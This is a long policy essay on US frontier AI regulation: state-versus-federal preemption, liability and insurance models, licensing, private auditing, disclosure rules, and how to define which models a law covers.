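Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also displace state law expressly. Sometimes Congress takes over a whole subject, as it did with the radiation safety of nuclear plants. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new reactors on economic grounds, but a ban based on radiation safety would have been invalid. California had argued that new plants could become unexpectedly expensive without a permanent place to store waste.

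Congress has not preempted state AI safety laws, so companies that challenge a state AI law often rely on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The main recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all pork eaten in California comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, ruling that a state law that doesn't favor local companies isn't invalid just because it affects how people do business in other states.

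*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) concludes that the frontier safety laws would probably survive such a challenge because they treat local and outside developers alike. Opponents prefer to cite *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down an Arizona order that required cantaloupes grown there to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a law that treats everyone equally can still fail if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock reads *Ross* as leaving little room for this argument. That reading may go slightly too far, since six of the nine justices said judges could still weigh burdens against benefits. But Arizona's order was only meant to improve its growers' reputation, and the Court noted in *Pike* that it was not a safety law. A judge would also find it hard to call SB 53's burden excessive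 when developers already publish similar plans voluntarily.

A state power to stop releases would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a reporting duty, because it could burden trade much more heavily. If developers can't screen users by state, just as Anthropic couldn't screen them by nationality in June, an order from one state could make a model unavailable nationwide.

States also have few people who can judge what developers send them. California directs incident reports to an office that mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York will get help from a new Binghamton University research center, which started with $55 million in donations and capital. Neither state can require the National Security Agency to share its classified tests.

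### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order against "onerous" state AI laws. It could not cancel any of them, as Bullock points out, because a President can't preempt state law by himself. Instead, it told federal officials to put pressure on states:

- The Attorney General was to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, which she did in January.
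- The Commerce Department was to list onerous laws and withhold some broadband grants from states that had them.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace state ones.

A leaked draft of the order criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculative. The final version left out both passages and named only Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

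Courts have hardly tested the order's legal theories. The AI company xAI sued over the Colorado law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. The department argued that the law forced companies to discriminate (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*). Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

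The department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September, a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed. No court appears to have ruled on a frontier safety law.

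In July, the FTC voted to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's original one is invalid where it conflicts with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. The threat to broadband grants is legally weak too. In Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), former Commerce Department adviser Brian McGrail points out that the grant statute never mentions AI. He thinks the major questions doctrine would also apply.

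Political and financial pressure has deterred state AI laws more effectively than litigation. More than $21 billion in broadband money is at stake, and some Missouri lawmakers hesitated over an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million of it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier safety law much like California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate. Illinois passed its law despite the pressure. The order has therefore discouraged legislation most in states led by the President's own party.

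### What Congress might displace

Congress clearly could preempt these laws. The June 2026 House draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would probably have affected the three frontier safety laws most, but development and use are hard to separate. A chatbot law, for example, may require a company to change how it trains a model.

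The FRONTIER Act of July is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A judge might read "new" as exempting laws already in force, though the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The three areas also don't clearly include a power to stop a release, so a state might still be able to create one.

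Trahan's November revision would make the federal law a floor, displacing only weaker state laws. Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. A state law that requires better audits but allows slower reports is harder to judge, and Trahan has not published the full text, which might specify who decides.

### One national rule or several state ones

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. His example, reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. Such conflicts hurt small companies most because they can't afford lawyers for every state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes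 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and its estimate that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions.

This argument is much weaker for frontier safety laws. Only three states have them, the laws are similar, and they mainly cover a few very large companies. A developer can satisfy all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one.

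A better argument for a single national rule is that if California's requirements apply in practice to the whole country, people in Ohio live under a law written by legislators they can't vote out. Catastrophes also cross state lines, and even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks.

The main argument for state laws is that nothing federal has replaced them. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and tell states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). State laws also give other lawmakers experience to draw on. Illinois copied much of its law from California and New York, then added audits, and the House draft borrowed from all three. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to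 find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. A three-year freeze would interrupt this process, and Fiefia objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI." States may soon have more to contribute, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, as Lau and colleagues report.

The two arguments apply to different powers. States can add audits or faster reporting without burdening the rest of the country much, so a federal minimum that states can exceed suits those duties. But if any state could stop a release, the most cautious one might decide for the whole country. The example rule would work better if Congress gave that power only to the federal government and created a federal agency able to use it.

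### Why the threat of damages falls short

Liability can encourage safety without any official approving a model. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Officials don't have to know which precaution is best, which is an advantage when developers understand their models better than regulators do.

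Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $200 million and lowers the chance of the $1.3 trillion disaster in the cost-benefit example by 1 in 1,000. The safeguard is worth $1.3 billion to society. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that.

| What the developer would pay after a disaster | Value of the safeguard to the developer | Would it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
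| The full $1.3 trillion | $1.3 billion | Yes |
| Everything it has, $100 billion | $100 million | No |
| $100 billion, but victims win only half the time | $50 million | No |

Victims who sue a developer might well lose, because they usually have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Causation could be hard to prove if, for example, someone who made a pathogen had used several companies' models as well as textbooks, and then destroyed the records. A court might also decide that the attacker's crime, not the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause.

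People who are killed can't sue either. Their relatives usually can, but the damages often depend on lost income and support, which may come to much less than the $13 million per life in that example.

Damages can still deter smaller disasters. A developer worth $100 billion could pay the damages from an accident just above the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, so the threat of a lawsuit would be credible if victims could prove their case.

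### The nuclear insurance pool

In the 1950s private insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for only $60 million, and companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from reactor owners, and in 2024 it extended the act to 2065.

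The money now comes in layers:

1. The owner must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly installments. With about 95 reactors and a 5 percent surcharge, this comes to nearly $16 billion.
3. Above a total of roughly $16 billion, the companies owe nothing more. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, which taxpayers might have to fund.

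The act also makes it easier for victims of a severe accident to win compensation. Companies give up many of their usual legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness, but only if federal regulators formally declare the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Regulators declined to do so for Three Mile Island. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs from that accident.

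The pool gives each owner a reason to worry about every other owner's plant. That may help explain why the industry founded an institute after Three Mile Island to inspect and grade plants. Frontier developers could benefit from a similar arrangement, since they can judge one another's precautions better than most officials can.

The limit on liability also has drawbacks. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation since the 2011 disaster, about four times the American limit. An American owner whose reactor melts down pays the pool no more per reactor than owners whose plants ran safely, so its main reasons to be careful are the possible loss of the plant and the response of regulators.

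A pool would be smaller for AI because there are so few developers. Six developers could raise $16 billion by paying about $2.7 billion each, but each would have to pay about $217 billion to cover the $1.3 trillion disaster. Congress might be tempted to offer developers a low liability limit in return for joining, which would give them even less reason to buy the $200 million safeguard.

### Stronger forms of liability

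The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a combination of remedies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One is strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm its model causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as using explosives. Victims would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The developer still couldn't pay more than it had, so in the example the safeguard would never be worth more than $100 million to it. Strict liability might also discourage useful models, because a developer would pay for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

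Compulsory insurance would make more money available, and an insurer could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But the developer would need at least $200 billion of cover before the safeguard paid for itself. Private insurers provide only $500 million per nuclear site after almost 70 years of commercial nuclear power, and they would have even less experience to draw on when pricing AI risks. An insurance requirement is more realistic for accidents that cause about a billion dollars in damage, and Congress would have to keep it from shutting out small developers who pose little risk.

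Weil's most unusual proposal is for courts to award punitive damages for near misses. If a model caused $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming the $1.3 trillion disaster, a court would add $1.3 billion in punitive damages for the risk the developer took. The developer would then pay for the risk while it was still solvent and people were still alive to sue.

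Punitive damages of this kind would address the problem directly, but current law makes them difficult to award. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behavior. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be 130 times the compensation. The jury would also need the same unreliable probability estimate that makes cost-benefit analysis difficult. A developer facing such a penalty might hide near misses, which would undermine the reporting duties in state laws. Congress could reduce that risk by fining concealment heavily and lowering the penalty for incidents that developers promptly reported.

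Lawmakers are also considering ways to reduce liability. One of the auditing laws California passed in September 2026 allows companies to use voluntary audits to help limit their liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits over harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. This protection might attract more auditors, but it would also give them less reason to be thorough, since they couldn't be sued for carelessness.

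A federal rule could weaken liability even if Congress didn't intend it to. In 2000 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit against Honda for selling a car without a driver's airbag, even though the federal statute had a clause preserving injury lawsuits. The Court ruled this way because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints. If Congress passes the example rule, it should say plainly whether a developer that passes the tests can still be sued.

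### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

Some plaintiffs are suing without waiting for harm to occur. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

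Plaintiffs can use California's unfair competition law to seek a court order stopping an unfair practice, without having to seek damages. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. In 2023, the state's supreme court made this requirement easier for organizations to meet when it let a medical association count staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy. A company sued under this law may argue that California chose to regulate frontier AI development through SB 53, not to ban it. That defense might fail, because a practice is exempt from the unfair competition law only if another law clearly permits it.

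Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws, so this kind of lawsuit might survive it. A victory for the nonprofits would go much further than the example rule, because a judge would stop development across several companies without first testing any particular model for a dangerous capability.

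## Choosing who checks the technology: licensing agencies, private auditors or disclosure

Under the version of the example rule most likely to survive in court, developers test their own models and officials have 30 days to object. Congress could instead require developers to wait for an agency's approval, to hire government-licensed auditors, or only to publish what they find. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, because an approval system would keep the model off the market until officials were satisfied, while auditors and disclosure rules would usually let the developer release it.

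### Approval before release

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, or put a new type of airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. Mark and Scher use both agencies, along with the NRC, as models for AI. They would require approval before a company trains a powerful model, publishes its weights or sells access to it. Applied to the example rule, approval would work like this:

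1. The developer finishes a model and tests it for the named capabilities.
2. It gives the agency its results and access to the model, so that officials can repeat tests or add their own.
3. Officials approve the release, refuse it or ask for better safeguards.
4. After a refusal, the developer can fix the problem and apply again, or sue.

The main advantage of licensing is that the company has to produce the evidence. A drug company pays for trials because it can't sell the drug without them, and an AI developer would have the same reason to answer the agency's questions. Officials would not first have to prove that a disaster was likely. But the government usually has to justify a restriction on speech, so a judge who regarded an AI model as speech might put the burden back on the agency.

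A drug's effects are also easier to test, because trials can measure them in thousands of patients who resemble the drug's later users. No developer can run a trial to find out whether terrorists will use its model to make a pathogen, so officials would have to decide how much reassurance indirect tests provide.

Several bills would require developers to get federal approval for advanced AI. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would have created a new federal agency to issue permits for frontier AI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*. In September 2025 Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that developers could not release a system until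 it met the bill's safety criteria. The department would also use what it learned to recommend permanent certification and licensing rules, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. The department's laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, so their staff could judge whether a model's answers about such weapons were dangerous.

### Power to block a model without approving the rest

Other proposals would let officials stop a dangerous model without making every developer wait for permission. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Officials could block certain models they judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. In September the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

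The SAFE AI Act would provide "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar power. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that defied it could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the reporting rules. An order could also cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

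An emergency power helps only if officials recognize the emergency in time. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that current proposals leave the triggers undefined. The FRONTIER Act does define "imminent catastrophic risk", but only as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of serious harm. Read literally, this definition would let the Secretary stop a model that carries such a chance today, even if the harm might be years away. A judge might well read "imminent" more narrowly, and neither side would know which reading applied until a case reached court.

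Chemical regulation shows how much the default matters when an agency doesn't act. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency acted. Congress then required the EPA to decide on each new chemical before production could begin. Companies can no longer proceed simply because officials ran out of time, but reviews have often taken much longer than 90 days.

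The example rule uses the older default, so its strength depends on the agency's staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes the same criticism of a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block any. Developers could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline.

A first check at release may also come too late. On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts thought this would not stop the most dangerous advances. Democratic Representative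 Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control."

### Would licensing protect large companies?

Early regulation can entrench the companies best able to comply and discourage new ones from entering the market, according to an essay in Lawfare. People suspected OpenAI of seeking this advantage in May 2023, when Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", so OpenAI evidently did not see licensing as a reliable way to keep out rivals.

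The evidence from the drug industry is mixed. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, and the trials cost far more. Small biotechnology companies still discover many drugs but often sell them to large companies that can afford the rest of the process.

Licensing would exclude few small companies from frontier AI at present, because training a leading model already costs so much. The risk of excluding them would grow if computing became cheaper while the legal compute threshold stayed the same, because a license could then become a new developer's main expense. A licensing law should therefore exempt models whose capabilities are well below the frontier, even if they exceed an old compute threshold.

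### Licensed private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government license private regulators. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of some risk, and each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes, and the government would revoke the license of any that failed.

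California's SB 813 connected this idea to liability. An early version from 2025 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That would have encouraged certification without requiring it, but it could have weakened the threat of damages whenever a certifier made a mistake. Virginia has ordered only a study of private verification, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

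The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would create two kinds of audit. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety plans. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plans were good enough. The second requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would be exempt from it.

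To pass, a developer would have to reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed it, given the probability and size of both. Under the bill, a private company would therefore have to make the same cost-benefit judgment that agencies find difficult, and revisit it at least every six months.

The verification organization would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any weakness, and the organization would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. But the developer could release a model without a favorable report, and only the Secretary could order a stop.

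Supporters value the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far and praises it for not writing technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted private verification, argues that competing organizations can improve their methods faster than Congress can revise a statute. These organizations could also pay researchers more than the government can.

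Critics doubt that enough qualified auditors exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the market would take years to build, while the July bill would displace state laws immediately. The bill's timetable supports this objection, since the first required assessments might come more than 18 months after the bill became law. Commerce would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable organization received a license.

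A shortage of auditors could also hurt new developers. The newsletter writer amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, compares the shortage to bridge inspections that only three firms may carry out, with a nine-month wait for each. The article also cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support some of the FRONTIER Act's provisions, and that Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review.

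A more basic weakness is that customers and officials can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one when disasters are rare. Suppose a careless auditor lets the yearly chance of a disaster rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a disaster is still about 90 percent. During that time, the auditor would keep its license and might win clients by charging less.

### Boeing and the credit-rating agencies

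Aviation shows why a government might delegate safety checks to private experts, and how delegation can fail. The FAA has long let some employees of manufacturers approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do this work itself. Flying became very safe during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, so delegation can work.

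In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know about it. The pilots' manuals did not mention the software. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

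Delegation contributed to the failure. Since 2009, Boeing had selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. Before that, they had reported directly to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents saw signs of undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA power to approve the people chosen for these jobs and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

But a government agency with full control can also make a bad decision. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, and the agency let it keep flying. The case supports keeping enough expertise in government to question what a company reports, and checking again when the company changes its product.

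Credit-rating agencies were separate from the companies whose bonds they rated, so those companies lacked the direct control that Boeing had over the people checking its work. But since the 1970s, most agencies had earned their fees from the companies they rated. Regulators relied on the ratings to decide what banks and other institutions could safely hold. A bank that disliked the rating one agency was likely to give a mortgage investment could hire another agency.

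The federal commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Competition for fees contributed to the bad ratings, as did models that gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, which had not happened for decades. AI auditors could fail for the same two reasons, since they would compete for a few rich clients and assess the risk of disasters that have almost no precedent.

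In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign rating agencies to such investments. The final law required only a study, and issuers still generally choose their own rating agencies.

### Who chooses the auditor, and what can it order?

There is good evidence from pollution audits that assigning auditors can help. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, auditors were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The economists changed several things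 at once, so the result doesn't show how much assignment alone helped. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than checking a judgment about catastrophic risk.

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. It would also add audit and disclosure rules for companies that let AI do most of the work of developing its own successors. Without the revised text, the July version remains the main guide to how the audits would work:

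- **Assignment.** The developer chooses its verification organization. Commerce must find that the organization is independent of the AI industry, though the industry would pay it.
- **Access.** The organization may see unredacted records and systems and speak to staff, as far as its work reasonably requires. Developers may impose narrow security rules, and the organization must report any serious limits on what it saw.
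- **Corrections.** The organization recommends changes, but the bill does not require the developer to adopt them. Commerce can order another assessment to check the findings or the developer's progress.

Access is the best designed of these three provisions. The Commerce Department should assign the organizations and pay them from a common fund, because losing one client could ruin an organization. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, and an organization with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if it offended one.

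Officials also need a power between making a recommendation and issuing an emergency order. Even Fathom, which strongly supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix weaknesses early. Commerce could order a specific correction after hearing from the developer. Giving that power to the auditor would be unwise, because courts generally allow private bodies to advise an agency only if officials keep control of the decision.

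Anthropic's draft bill would also rely on outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, CNA reported. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that this still creates a conflict of interest. The example of the rating agencies supports that objection, since an evaluator that is paid whatever it finds can still lose the next contract.

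### Disclosure without a gatekeeper

A disclosure law leaves the release decision with the developer, which tests the finished model and publishes a summary before releasing it. The developer also holds almost all of the information, and it removes trade secrets and security details from what the public sees. If a model does badly in a test, the developer may have to report the result but can usually still release the model.

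CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American and foreign proposals repeatedly include four requirements: a safety plan, its publication, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risk. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly follow this approach. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes even the FRONTIER Act as "a visibility bill at heart", though the act also includes an emergency power.

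Disclosure can change companies' behavior without a regulator ordering the change. A 1986 law made American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, and reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Other regulations and changes in how companies estimated their releases probably explain part of the fall. The public could also compare factories because they reported in pounds. AI developers choose many of their own tests, so a reader often can't tell whether one company's model is safer or its test was easier.

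Incident reports may be more useful because they describe something that happened. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report certain incidents, including stolen model weights and a loss of control. Large developers would also summarize the risks of internal use for the government, normally every three months. These reports would give an agency some of the evidence it needs to write a later rule. But incident reports would come after the event, which is too late for an open-weight model.

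Disclosure also depends on employees who notice what a company has left out. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The June House draft also contained protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Protection should also cover warnings about dangers that break no law, because an employee who thinks a safety plan permits a reckless release may have no violation to report.

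Developers can accept disclosure more easily than approval because it rarely delays a product, and small companies can afford it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Truthout, doubts that anything will reduce the risks unless it changes companies' incentives to test models and fix problems. She is probably right about the most dangerous models, because a company in a close race may prefer an embarrassing report to a three-month delay.

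### Matching the design to the task

There are about five frontier developers, so the government doesn't need a large private market to test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent at this scale. They would also let officials combine test results with classified intelligence. Private auditors seem better suited to ongoing work inside a company, such as checking its security and internal use of models. Every frontier developer could publish its plans and report incidents, since these duties cost relatively little.

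That combination would still require CAISI or another agency to hire many more experts. If Congress won't pay for them, assigning auditors and giving the government power to order corrections would be a better fallback than an approval system that officials can't operate.

| | Agency approval | Private auditors | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slowest, and a backlog delays every model | Little delay to each release, but the market may take years to build | Fastest |
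| Expertise needed | Enough government testers for every covered model | Skilled auditors, plus officials who can judge their work | Least in government, though outsiders must interpret the reports |
| Legal exposure | Highest, especially for open-weight models | Moderate if officials make the binding decisions | Lowest if the law requires only facts |
| Danger of capture | Developers or the President may put pressure on officials | Auditors may try to please the clients who pay them | Developers choose much of what they test and reveal |
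| Structural limit it eases | Missing evidence, because developers must supply it | Low government pay and slow changes to test methods | Lack of a public record for later laws and rules |
| Structural limit it leaves | Shortage of staff and political control of the agency | Rare disasters, which make bad auditors hard to identify | No power to stop a dangerous release |

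## Writing laws that can be revised as the technology changes

Whether an agency or a private auditor checks AI models, a statute has to say which models it covers, and that definition may go out of date before the rest of the law. California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. An account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single training run.

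In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, one model above the law's threshold, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But it must publish a report before releasing a model only if that model is itself above the threshold. A company could therefore be covered by the law and still release its best model without a report, if that model is below the threshold.

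Eight months before California's governor signed the law, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were assuming better models would come from larger training runs, just as developers were turning to other methods.

### Choosing what to measure

Computing power is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an auditor can check it against records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the governor, accepted computing power as a first filter but not as a measure of risk.

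Since June, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 4 × 10^24 in three. The lower threshold would then cover that capability for only about two years.

Developers can also move work outside the training run. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments and making training data. A law could count all the computation a company uses to improve its models, but companies would then have a reason to relabel that work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies can't evade by relabeling, and would rather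 count too much than too little. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. That would be hard to evade, but it would give the company no reason to move computing power into safety work.

Measuring the model itself is difficult. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.876, looks more advanced by this measure than its o3, at 0.902. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, 149 to 137. A legal limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also points out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss.

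An index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is harder to manipulate because a developer would have to weaken its product or lie to lower its score. But a model trained mainly on biology could score low on a general index and still be dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has a scale on which each extra point always represents the same improvement. This matters less for a law that only needs a threshold than for measuring the speed of progress, but Congress still could not assume that a score of 150 would indicate the same danger in five years. Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant capabilities are already getting harder to measure.

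Revenue is easy to check, but it is a weak indicator of danger. A start-up can spend billions of investors' dollars on a powerful model before it sells anything, and a developer that releases its model's weights for free may earn very little. A fixed revenue threshold also covers more companies as prices rise.

Congress could instead classify companies by their size and spending, and cover every advanced model they make. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a valuation above $10 billion, annual AI research spending above $500 million and more than 500 AI employees among its tests. This approach would cover Anthropic even if its next model needed very little computation. A company might try to stay below these thresholds by splitting up or by taking free computing time from an investor instead of money, so the law would have to count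 affiliates together and value donated computing at the market price. The law would still miss a small team that built something dangerous cheaply.

No single measure works for long. The most sensible combination is to use spending and computation to decide who has to run a quick test, then use the result to decide which models need a full examination.

### Who has to act

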